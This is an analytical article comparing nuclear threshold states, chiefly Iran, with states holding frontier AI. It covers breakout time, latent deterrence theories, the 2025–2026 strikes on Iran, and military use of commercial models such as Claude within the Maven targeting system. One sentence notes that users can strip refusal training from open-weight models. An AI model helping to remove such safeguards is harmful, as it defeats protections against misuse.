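# Nuclear threshold status and frontier AI: can a state stably stop short of a weapon?

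## What is a nuclear threshold state, and why compare it with a state that has frontier AI?

A nuclear threshold state is a country that has no nuclear weapon but could build one quickly if its leaders decided to. Iran is the best-known recent case. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of its atomic energy organisation, compared the country's position to having made a car's engine and gearbox but not having assembled the car. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) counts about thirty governments that explored nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s, and most of those that came near the threshold stopped short of it or turned back.

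The comparison with artificial intelligence depends on what a threshold state still has to do to get a weapon. In early 2025 Iran had uranium that it could have turned into bomb material within days, but it had no bomb. To build one, it still had to do work that nuclear power does not require, and its rivals could watch for that work. A state that owns the most capable AI models may have no comparable work left to do. If so, its rivals already face the capability they fear, and the state can no longer stop just short of it.

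### Latency, hedging and the threshold

A state has nuclear latency if it has the technical capacity to build a nuclear weapon but has not built one. Much of this capacity comes with an ordinary civilian programme, because a country that enriches uranium for its reactors or separates plutonium from spent fuel learns to make the material for a bomb, whether or not it intends to build one. A state is hedging if it deliberately keeps the option of a weapon open without exercising it.

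The usual definition of hedging comes from *Never Say Never Again* (2003) by Ariel Levite, a former senior official of the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission. Levite described a national strategy of maintaining, or at least appearing to maintain, a viable option to acquire nuclear weapons fairly fast, within several weeks to a few years, using the country's own technical capacity. Appearance matters because a state can get some of the benefit by bluffing. *Iran's Nuclear Programme* (Bowen and Moran, 2014) shortens the definition to "nuclear latency with intent".

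A threshold state is at an advanced stage of nuclear hedging. Levite and Dalton say a state has reached the threshold once it could have a first working device about three to six months after its leaders gave the order. They roughly place a merely latent state more than two years away and an ordinary hedger more than six months away. In their view, a state has passed the threshold if it has already made the cores and other components and only has to assemble them, which specialists call being "a screwdriver's turn away." India and Pakistan were in that position in the 1990s.

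Japan shows how much these labels depend on how analysts interpret a state's motives. In 2003 Levite called Japan the most salient example of hedging to date. Dalton and Levite (2024), in *Iran's Nuclear Threshold Challenge*, instead classify it as a clear case of latency, because they see no deliberate plan for a weapon behind its large stock of plutonium. Analysts have a poor record of judging such motives. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that both intelligence estimates and academic studies have ascribed a desire for weapons to states that had little or none.

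International law leaves room for all of this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges states without nuclear weapons not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them, but it does not define manufacture, and a member can withdraw on security grounds with ninety days' notice. Levite and Dalton think the negotiators knew they were leaving this room, since many governments would renounce the bomb only if they could keep the option of building one in an emergency.

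### The steps to a bomb

The technical work falls into four parts. They overlap in time, since a team can design the explosives long before anyone has the uranium.

1. **Producing fissile material.** A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium in the form of a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Power reactors typically use uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, research reactors can use 20%, and weapons typically use about 90%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The same kind of machine does all of it. Above 20% the peaceful uses are few.
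2. **Making the metal core.** Technicians convert the enriched gas to powder and then to metal, which they cast and machine into shape. Levite and Dalton list both the conversion to metal and the casting among activities with few legitimate civilian uses today, though no treaty forbids either.
3. **Designing and testing the explosive package.** In an implosion device a shell of chemical high explosive squeezes the core rapidly and evenly until the chain reaction can sustain itself. Engineers can rehearse this with a "cold" test, which contains no fissile material, or prove it with a nuclear explosion. The package has no ordinary civilian use. Some governments did once speak of peaceful nuclear explosions, and India gave that name to its test of 1974.
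4. **Fitting it to a missile.** The warhead has to be small and light enough for the missile to carry. Missiles have other uses, in conventional war or, as rockets, in launching satellites. A miniaturised nuclear warhead has none.

The weaponization gap is the additional work and time needed to turn a civilian capability into a usable weapon. Most of the work is making the core and the explosive package and fitting the warhead. Levite and Dalton also include the military work of setting up a chain of command, training crews, and establishing procedures to keep the weapons safe and ready. Because of this gap, a state can accumulate nuclear material and still truthfully say that nobody is working on a bomb, as the political scientist George Quester pointed out in the 1970s.

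The gap is hard to observe. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, checks fissile material and the activities around it, but has no routine mandate to investigate warhead design, missiles or military preparations. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) notes that a state could hide the later steps more easily than enrichment, and that outsiders would find progress in them harder to quantify. Existing monitoring systems would very likely detect a nuclear test, however, and even preparations for one can be discovered. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States found that South Africa was readying a test site in the Kalahari desert. Rivals depend on their own intelligence services to detect less visible work.

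### Breakout time and the 2015 Iran deal

Breakout time is how long a state would need to go from its permitted or declared position to the dangerous capability. Officials discussing Iran used the term more narrowly, to mean the time needed to make enough fissile material for one bomb. The IAEA's benchmark for that amount is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

The length of this period depends on how many centrifuges a state runs, how good they are, and how much partly enriched uranium it can feed into them. The partly enriched uranium has a large effect because most of the work of enrichment comes at the start. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238, the unwanted isotope, for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment there are 26, at 20% there are four, and at 60% there are two for every three. By the Arms Control Association's estimate, enriching to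 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, so a state with a stockpile at that level has already done most of the work.

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The US government had told its negotiators to seek a breakout time of one year for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). They could trade one limit against another, such as allowing a larger stockpile in return for fewer centrifuges. The final deal let Iran keep 6,104 centrifuges of its oldest type installed and enrich with 5,060 of them for ten years. For fifteen years it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride at that level. Uranium makes up about two-thirds of the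 gas by weight, so the permitted stock contained some 7 kilograms of uranium-235, well short of the amount needed for a bomb.

A rough calculation comes close to the official figure of twelve months. During the negotiations the Washington Institute, a think tank, estimated that 6,500 of these centrifuges, starting from natural uranium, would take about nine months. At the same rate, 5,060 would take about eleven and a half. The institute also estimated that starting with 500 kilograms of low-enriched gas would cut the time for 6,500 machines to seven to eight months. The official figure thus depended partly on assumptions about how many machines would break, how quickly Iran's engineers could rearrange the rest for higher enrichment, and how much material would go to waste.

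The United States left the deal in 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step, drastically shortening its breakout time. In 2021 it started enriching to 60%. By June 2025, when Israeli and American air strikes hit its enrichment plants, it had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level, which the IAEA estimated was enough for ten weapons if enriched further, Scientific American reported.

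| Date | Time to make material for one bomb | Time for the weapon itself | Estimate given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, before an interim deal | 2 to 3 months | no figure | Arms Control Association |
| 2015 deal in force | at least 1 year | about 1 year | Congressional Research Service |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | about 1 year | Arms Control Association |
| Spring 2022 | as little as 1 week | about 1 year | Congressional Research Service |
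| Just before June 2025 | within a week, for several bombs | likely within 6 months | Arms Control Association |

Smetana (2025), in *How Iran Overplayed its Hand*, cites an even shorter breakout time for 2025, two or three days.

Between the deal and the spring of 2022, the time Iran needed to make the material fell about fiftyfold, while the estimated time to build the weapon itself did not change. In 2015 American intelligence assumed that Iran could enrich uranium and work on the warhead at the same time. The total time therefore depended on the slower task, and two tasks of a year each would take one year in all. Once Iran could make the material in a week, the time to a bomb depended almost entirely on weaponization, which breakout time does not cover.

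Officials preferred the narrower measure, breakout time, because fissile material is the main bottleneck and inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh gas. Estimates of the remaining work are much less certain. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, told Congress that Iran would need several months to produce an actual weapon, but he didn't explain his assumptions. Breakout time also leaves out secret plants, which American intelligence long considered Iran's more likely route. And it measures progress toward only a single untested bomb, which would be a poor deterrent for a country that had just provoked its neighbors.

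### Frontier AI and the argument from the missing step

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The same model can write software, explain chemistry and draft a plan. Developers train it by running large amounts of text and other data through computers, which make many small adjustments to a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, to improve its performance. Anyone with a file of the trained weights and enough suitable computers can run the model.

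Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, used in this process. Like a centrifuge count, it is a physical quantity, tied to chips and electricity, that gives outsiders a rough idea of what a programme can produce. But a thief or a business partner can copy the resulting file of weights at almost no cost, which nobody can do with 25 kilograms of uranium.

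The stakes may differ as well. One new bomb would not let Iran dictate terms to the world. What worries some people about AI is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. They usually have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they fear that the first state to have it could pull away before anyone caught up. Rivals with that fear would want the leading state to have a stopping point: a level of capability at which it can halt, be seen to have halted, and still benefit. The case for thinking that there is none goes like this:

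1. Nuclear hedging is stable because a further visible step, weaponization, still separates the hedging state from a bomb.
2. Frontier AI has no such step. A state that owns the most capable models already holds power it can use.
3. Therefore a state with frontier AI cannot rest at a threshold.

The remaining step to a weapon is supposed to make the situation more stable for both sides. A rival can put off attacking as long as the hedging state has not taken that step, and the state can offer not to take it in return for being left alone. Dalton and Levite stress that threats are not enough, because leaders who expect punishment whether or not they cross the line have little reason to stay behind it. Such a bargain needs a line that both sides can recognise. If owning a frontier AI model already gives a state the power in question, it is hard to say where that line would be.

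The argument also needs a stronger opening claim than it first appears to. The conclusion follows only if nothing except weaponization can make hedging stable. If other things can, an AI state might find a substitute, perhaps inspection of its data centres or a cap on training compute.

Scholars dispute whether nuclear hedging is stable. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) argues that Iran's programme invited attack instead of deterring it. Levite and Dalton, writing after the same attacks, still think the threshold posture could endure and is more robust than it looks, though they grant that it carries serious risks. Fuhrmann argues in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* that latency can make a state safer, but that the obstacles are many. The remaining step to a bomb also may not explain why some states never built one. Levite and Dalton offer other explanations,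 including American security guarantees, the burden of staying at the threshold, and domestic opposition.

The claim about AI is no more secure. Before a military can fight with a model, it has to connect the model to its own networks and weapons, find out where the model fails, and train officers to work with it. This takes time and might look from outside much like weaponization. But some uses need far less preparation. A state that owns a model that finds flaws in a company's software can use it to look for flaws in a rival government's software without building anything new first.

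## Has stopping short of a bomb kept states safe?

Japan has been able to build a nuclear weapon for decades, and no rival has attacked it to prevent that. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026. Japan and Iran had both stopped short of a bomb and still had weaponization work to do, so stopping short alone can't explain why Iran was attacked and Japan was not.

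Long before these attacks, political scientists argued about whether the ability to build a bomb protects a state or endangers it. Much depends on what the state's rivals expect it to do if they leave it alone.

### Threatening to build a bomb while promising not to

In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč of Yugoslavia warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small plant for separating plutonium, so the threat had some technical basis. He added that whether this happened depended least of all on Yugoslavia. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, opens with this episode. Kukoč's threat also carried a promise that Yugoslavia might not build a bomb if it was left alone. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued in 1966 that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener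 also understands "And if you stop I won't."

Volpe (2017) argues in *Atomic Leverage* that a state struggles to make others believe both its threat to build a bomb and its promise not to build one in return for a concession. He studied compellence (getting another state to give something up) rather than deterrence (keeping it from acting). A state that is far from a bomb can easily make a believable promise, but few governments will take its threat seriously. As it gets closer, they start to believe the threat and stop believing the promise. To win back their trust, it has to give up more and more to prove its restraint, until it is giving up more than the concession is worth.

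Volpe finds that a state has most leverage when it can produce fissile material but can't yet turn it into a weapon. Without an enrichment or reprocessing plant, a state needs so long to make a bomb that others can expect to stop it. Fuhrmann counts eighteen countries that tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Only seven succeeded, and they took ten years on average to get a first demonstration plant running and fifteen to build a large one. A state with a working plant has already got through that delay. Because the plant also makes reactor fuel, the state can still offer to use it only for fuel and let inspectors check. Once the state can also turn the material into a weapon, other governments tend to assume that it will.

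Volpe tested the idea on South Korea, Japan and North Korea, and found the same sweet spot in all three. During the Cold War, Japanese officials threatened to keep their civilian nuclear programme free of restrictions unless the United States returned Okinawa, which it did in 1972. North Korea threatened in the early 1990s to make plutonium for weapons unless it received energy assistance. South Korea wanted to keep American troops from leaving in the 1970s, but it had less to bargain with because it was still trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The American ambassador warned that the purchase would endanger the whole security relationship.

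West Germany also used the prospect of a bomb to press Washington for protection (Fuhrmann 2025, *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*). Iran got results for a while. After its secret plants were exposed, it opened talks to ward off an attack, and in 2015 it traded limits on enrichment for sanctions relief. By 2023 it had moved well beyond Volpe's middle zone.

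These cases are better evidence about bargaining than about safety. Most of the states that gained something by bargaining were American allies, which Washington was never likely to bomb. However, Volpe suggests that the same tension may also trouble a state that only wants to deter an attack.

### Deterrence without weapons

Fuhrmann's theory deals with safety directly. He describes three ways in which a state without a bomb might deter an attack:

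- **Deterrence by proliferation.** The state threatens to build nuclear weapons if a rival attacks. The punishment is that the rival will have to live with another nuclear power.
- **Deterrence by delayed attack.** The state threatens to assemble a bomb during the war and use it.
- **Deterrence by doubt.** The state gets so close to a bomb that rivals can't be sure it doesn't already have one.

Each has weaknesses. The punishment comes late, so an attacker may hope to destroy the programme or win the war first. Building a bomb is expensive and can lead to sanctions or the loss of allies, which makes the threat less believable. The threat may also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants.

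Doubt about whether Iraq had a bomb did not protect it in the Gulf War. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme to build a crude bomb by the following April. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition against him, worried that Iraq might already have one. The coalition attacked anyway and freed Kuwait in February 1991.

Fuhrmann thinks a state can reduce these problems if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, if the stakes are high enough to make its threat believable, and if it shows restraint, meaning that its leaders have made no firm decision to build a bomb. A plant shortens the delay before punishment and shows that the state is serious, since plants are expensive and use up political goodwill. Having several scattered sites also makes a country harder to disarm. Obeying inspection agreements and avoiding warhead work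 help to convince others of the state's restraint.

He disagrees with Volpe about how close to a bomb a state should get. He thinks being technically closer is better for deterrence as long as rivals still believe in the state's restraint, but Volpe doubts that they will.

Neither author puts it this way, but a simple inequality shows what divides them. Suppose a rival is considering an attack to stop a state from getting a bomb. Let *n* be the probability that the state gets a bomb if the rival leaves it alone, *a* the probability that it gets one after an attack, and *C* the cost to the rival of facing that bomb. Let *B* be everything else the rival expects to gain from attacking, minus its military losses. The threat to build a bomb deters the attack only if

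*B* < (*a* − *n*) × *C*

If the rival thinks the state has a 20% chance of getting a bomb without an attack (*n*) and a 60% chance after one (*a*), attacking makes the bomb 40 percentage points more likely, and the rival has a good reason to hold back. If it puts *n* at 70% and *a* at 30%, attacking makes the bomb 40 points less likely. The programme then gives the rival a reason to attack, and the rival may do so even if it expects heavy losses.

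A state far from a bomb has a low *a*, because its rival would have years to stop it. Moving closer raises *a*, which is why Fuhrmann favours it, but Volpe worries that it may also raise *n*. The state can make its threat more credible by building more centrifuges, but it has less control over *n*, because *n* is the rival's belief.

### What the statistics show

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, listed every enrichment and reprocessing plant they could identify from 1939 to 2012. They found 241 plants in 31 countries, and ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons. They then added a variable for whether each state had such a plant to an existing statistical model of international disputes, which can be threats, shows of force or attacks. The model covers 1945 to 2000, and each observation is a pair of countries in one year, with one as the possible attacker and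 the other as the possible target.

A dispute was nearly 40% less likely if the possible target had nuclear latency, with the other variables held at their averages. This association remained when the model accounted for active weapons programmes. In one version of the model, latent states were also 77% more likely to start disputes, but this result disappeared once the model included weapons programmes.

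The authors call these findings preliminary. A country that can build an enrichment plant may differ from its neighbours in ways the model doesn't capture. The measure is also crude, because it treats a country with one small laboratory the same as one with a commercial plant, and about 40% of the plants were laboratories.

Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark found no such protection in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017). They used a different research design, counted only violent disputes, and found that latent states were no less likely to be targets. But these states were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes. The two studies could both be right if latency discourages threats and shows of force but does little to stop a rival that is ready to fight. The result on violent disputes matters more for a state worried about air strikes.

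Fuhrmann objects that both studies average together states that were content to wait and states that were racing for a bomb, though the two groups should fare differently. He separated them in a later project, which he summarised in a lecture (Fuhrmann 2024, *Influence Without Arms*). He measured how similarly pairs of rival countries voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. Using a difference-in-differences design, he compared the change in voting similarity after one rival gained an enrichment or reprocessing capability with the change over the same period in similar pairs where neither rival gained one.

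The rivals' voting became 8 to 12% more similar for at least six years when the newly capable state showed restraint, but 10 to 32% less similar when it was racing for a bomb. Fuhrmann also reports that restrained states had fewer international crises, and that those racing for a bomb ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

UN votes are very different from bombing raids, but the two groups differ in the way Fuhrmann's theory predicts. The harder problem is that Fuhrmann used hindsight and opened archives to decide which programmes were restrained, and a rival has neither when it has to make that judgement.

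Secrecy seems to matter as well. *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mehta and Mattiacci, 2021) found that the United States made more cooperative overtures to states with nuclear latency when they openly declared their laboratory plants, and fewer when they tried to hide their facilities.

### Iran from October 2023 to the 2026 war

When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst on Iran, covers the next fifteen months in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* At the start of that period, Iran relied for its security on armed allies abroad (above all Hezbollah in Lebanon), a large arsenal of missiles and drones, and the option of building a bomb.

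For about six months Iran's nuclear option seemed to help it. Militias backed by Iran attacked American forces more than 170 times by early February 2024, and the United States responded cautiously until an attack killed three American soldiers. In November 2023 and March 2024 the United States declined to censure Iran at the IAEA. Western diplomats said it feared that Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme. In January 2024 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said on television that the country had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules. He may have overstated the programme's effect, since the United States also had other reasons to avoid a regional war.

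On 1 April 2024 Israel bombed the Iranian consulate in Syria, and on 13 April Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. Before Israel retaliated, the general in charge of protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that an Israeli attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Iranian officials had often threatened to expand the programme, but they had never threatened to build a weapon. Israel's retaliation was smaller than it had promised, destroying air-defence equipment that guarded a nuclear site but leaving the site itself alone. Officials in Tehran may well have concluded that the threat had worked.

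Over the rest of the year Iran lost most of its other protection. Israel killed Hezbollah's leaders and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles. Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October and did little damage. On 26 October Israel hit Iran's missile factories and eliminated its best air-defence systems. In December the Assad government fell in Syria, Iran's only allied state.

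Iran now had more reason to fear an attack on its nuclear sites than it had in April, yet its officials made far fewer threats to build a bomb. When a reporter asked Eslami shortly before the October strikes whether Iran might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, he stressed how many steps that would take. Brewer infers that Tehran had come to see such threats as likely to invite an attack.

Iran's scientists, meanwhile, were moving closer to a weapon. Around March 2024 American and Israeli intelligence noticed them doing computer modelling, metallurgy and explosives work that would be useful for a bomb. By July the US intelligence agencies had dropped their judgement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. In late 2024 or early 2025 Iran reportedly began to explore a cruder weapon that it could build faster. Both countries' agencies still believed that the supreme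 leader, Ali Khamenei, had not given the order to build a bomb.

In June 2025, Israel struck Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces, senior commanders and scientists whom it linked to weapons work. Brewer considers the evidence of weapons work a key factor in Israel's decision to attack. The United States also bombed the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, as well as tunnels at Esfahan. Iran's 60% enriched uranium survived because it was in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach.

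In February 2026 the two countries launched a much larger campaign to topple the Iranian government and destroy its conventional forces. They killed Khamenei. Iran struck American bases and energy sites around the Gulf and closed the Strait of Hormuz. After seven weeks of war and an unsteady ceasefire, Iran still had the uranium it had enriched to 60%, according to Dumbacher's *Better-Than-Nothing Deals*. Inspectors had not been able to visit the main nuclear sites since before the first attack.

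Brewer concludes that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. The timing fits, but fifteen months of evidence from one country isn't enough to show that the capability caused the insecurity. As the programme advanced, Iran was also losing its allies, its air defences and much of its missile production. American policy changed too. In October 2024 Israel considered striking the enrichment plants but held back. Brewer attributes this mainly to the Biden administration's objections, because Israel went ahead once a new president was willing to let it.

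A safer, narrower conclusion is that the ability to build a bomb did not make up for Iran's conventional weakness, and gave its enemies an extra reason to exploit that weakness. Iran's weapons work probably raised Israel's estimate of *n*, the chance of an Iranian bomb if Israel did nothing. Good intelligence and Iran's ruined air defences lowered *a*, the chance of a bomb after an attack. Once *a* fell below *n*, threatening to build a bomb could only make matters worse for Iran.

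### Did hedging fail, or only Iran's version of it?

Narang and Vaddi (2025), in *The North Korean Way of Proliferation*, think the June 2025 war ended a strategy that Iran had pursued, often successfully, since the 1980s. They expect other governments to conclude that they shouldn't wait to get the bomb, should assume that major powers will attack, and shouldn't count on diplomacy. They advise a would-be nuclear power to "be like Kim, not like Khamenei," though they plainly wish this advice were wrong. North Korea kept going through sanctions and broken-off talks and now has a growing arsenal.

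The second war strengthened their case. Chatham House's *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026) points out that Iran was in active negotiations both times its enemies attacked. Iraq and Libya were also attacked after giving up their weapons programmes, while North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, has so far not been. Tehran might conclude that it needs a bomb to be safe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) predicts that Iranian officials may come to regard their long stay at the threshold as a strategic mistake.

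The comparison with North Korea leaves out how dangerous it was to get the bomb. The United States contemplated military action against it in 1994, when the CIA thought there was an even chance that it already had one or two bombs. A state copying North Korea today would have to survive a similar period, against rivals who have just shown that they will strike. Iran's experience in 2024 suggests that those rivals might notice early. Iraq and Libya are also weak evidence about the threshold, since neither was close to a bomb when it was attacked, but they do show that giving up a programme doesn't bring lasting protection.

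In August 2026, after both wars, Fuhrmann's *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026) still rated Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as particularly well placed to deter others without a bomb. All three can make fissile material, and few foreign observers think any of them is secretly racing for a weapon. Japan has in the past extracted plutonium from spent fuel at its Rokkasho plant, and the IAEA monitors its stocks, as the Singapore institute RSIS (2026) notes. As vice president, Joe Biden warned Xi Jinping that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight" if Beijing didn't help to restrain North Korea.

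Two months before the June strikes, Fuhrmann wrote that Iran had the necessary technology but that some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build a bomb. Their belief made Iran's threats useless and strengthened the case for attacking it. He thought Iran might still deter an attack through delayed retaliation or doubt, because it could hide uranium and centrifuges and race for a bomb after being attacked. Iran's uranium did survive the first attack, but the prospect of such a race did not prevent a second.

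Brewer thinks the same facts are a problem for the theory because, on this reading, Iran met every condition for success and still failed. Iran could make fissile material, and the stakes were very high. Khamenei had apparently not decided to build a weapon, so the programme was still restrained by Fuhrmann's definition, though Brewer adds a caveat because of the weapons work.

The disagreement is over whether the theory requires a hedging state to actually hold back from building a bomb, or requires its rivals to believe that it is holding back. Iran is evidence against the first version. It doesn't refute the second, but that version is much less useful to a government, because a leader who knows he hasn't ordered a bomb can't be sure that his enemies know it. The second version still fits the logic of deterrence better, because a rival acts on what it believes.

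Japan's good record doesn't settle the matter either. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands all have American protection, and no state has come close to bombing their nuclear plants. Their restrained nuclear programmes may have kept them safe, or they might be just as safe with no enrichment plants at all. The best evidence would come from restrained threshold states with powerful enemies and no protector, but very few exist. Iran's fate is a serious warning for such a state, but it changes much less for an American ally that trusts the alliance.

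### What a stable stopping point requires

The arguments in these papers, together with Iran's experience, suggest four conditions under which a state can stop short of a dangerous capability and stay there. None of the papers lists such conditions itself.

1. **A further step exists.** The state must still have something important left to do before it has what its rivals fear. Otherwise it has nothing to promise not to do, and nothing to threaten them with.
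2. **Rivals can see the state taking it.** If they can't, they have to guess, and a cautious government will guess the worst. Attacks can make this harder. Dumbacher warns that the war may teach other hedging states to hide their work and avoid inspectors.
3. **The step takes longer than a response.** Suppose a weapon takes six months to build, and rivals need two months to notice and one to act. They have three months to spare and can afford to wait. If the work takes only two months, they can't wait for proof and have to act on suspicion.
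4. **Stopping pays.** The state must be better off staying where it is than going further. It needs some benefit from restraint, such as trade, security guarantees or relief from sanctions, and it needs to believe that its rivals won't attack while it holds back.

The first three conditions let a rival wait safely, but they don't make it want to wait. A slow final step even helps an attacker, because the hedging state can't retaliate with a weapon it hasn't finished. Only the fourth condition protects the state that has stopped, and much of it depends on that state's rivals.

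The first and third conditions held in June 2025, when Iran still had no bomb and Israel was confident that it could strike before Iran finished one. The second held only in part. Foreign intelligence agencies saw the modelling and the metallurgy, but these small moves fell short of a decision to build a bomb, so Israel had to judge whether Iran was taking that step or only preparing to. The fourth had largely ceased to hold. Iran was under sanctions and losing its defences, and it was bombed despite talking to Washington.

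Iran came closest to meeting all four conditions between 2015 and 2018, under the nuclear deal. Inspectors were monitoring its enrichment plants, Iran was at least a year away from a bomb, and it was getting sanctions relief in return. The fourth condition failed first, when the United States left the deal.

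## Is there a separate step between a frontier model and military power?

For a state with a frontier model, the equivalent of weaponization is whatever work is needed to turn the model into something its armed forces can fight with. The amount of work depends on the use. A model that finds software flaws is already nearly a weapon, but a state that uses a model to design a better missile still has to build the missile.

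### The case that no step remains

American soldiers and office workers now use the same commercial AI products. In August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to its internal AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The companies tune these models for government use, but the underlying abilities are the same ones they sell to everyone. A model that drafts contracts for a bank already has its full capabilities, unlike reactor fuel, which needs further enrichment before it can go into a bomb.

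A state also doesn't have to train a second model for military use. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the state needs only chips to run the copies, and the military can use the same chips that had been serving commercial customers.

Models also gain military skills as they gain general ones. A model trained to repair software learns where software is vulnerable, and one that can summarise company emails can also summarise intercepted ones. Developers train their models to refuse some dangerous requests, but users can undo that training in open-weight models, which anyone can download.

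Cheap copies change the economics of weapons research too. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, compares two ways to search for a new codebreaking method. Six mathematicians might produce one promising idea a year, for perhaps a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, an AI's idea could be a million times less promising than a human one and still be worth the money.

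This works only where answers are easy to check. The Los Alamos team grouped shaped explosive charges and submarine detection with code-breaking. That seems too optimistic, because a computer can confirm in moments that a code is broken, while a navy has to test submarine detection at sea.

Finally, a rival can't easily tell which use a state intends. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection for the research organisation RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical.

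### The case that most of the work remains

The simplest objection, from Dumbacher's *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), is that advanced AI is information technology and has no military effect until someone connects it to hardware or infrastructure.

The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, imagines an AI with a brilliant plan for drone swarms. An army would still need factories and production lines to build the drones, and people would have to make thousands of decisions about how to fight with them. Those people want different things and keep information from one another, and Fearon doubts that more intelligence can remove such conflicts.

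The gap appears even in ordinary office work. An American official told Vincent (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026) that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The government portal didn't let the official build agents or connect a model to an inbox. Generous and colleagues likewise found little ability to use the most powerful models for important defence needs, which they blamed on a shortage of computing infrastructure and slow procurement. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (*AI and International Security*, 2026) that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates the technology, not on the technology itself.

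An armed force also has to find out where a model fails. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that no two wars are alike, so data from Iraq and Afghanistan are a poor guide to the next war. A force can't fully test a targeting system before it has seen how the enemy hides.

Some of these delays are harder to shorten than others. Building a factory takes time whatever a government wants, but a government can relax its procurement rules and security reviews, and it will if it fears it is losing a war. A rival would therefore be unwise to rely on those rules and reviews for its safety.

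### Claude in the war on Iran

The clearest case of a commercial frontier model in combat is the US military's use of Claude against Iran in 2026. Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, was used inside a larger system, the Maven Smart System.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a system that puts data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources on a single map. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. An officer can choose a target the software has flagged, compare the forces that could hit it, order the strike and watch the outcome, all on one screen.

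Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Language models let analysts question the system in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by importance, and get a new list within minutes of a damage report. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

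On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets, about ten times what CSIS thinks was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reported that Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Palantir, which makes Maven, called the campaign the first large combat operation really driven by AI.

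Claude's own contribution is much less clear. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) rejects the common view that Claude was the main driver of American targeting, and gives more weight to Maven and the organisation around it. The fivefold figure comes from one anonymous official and measures only speed. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

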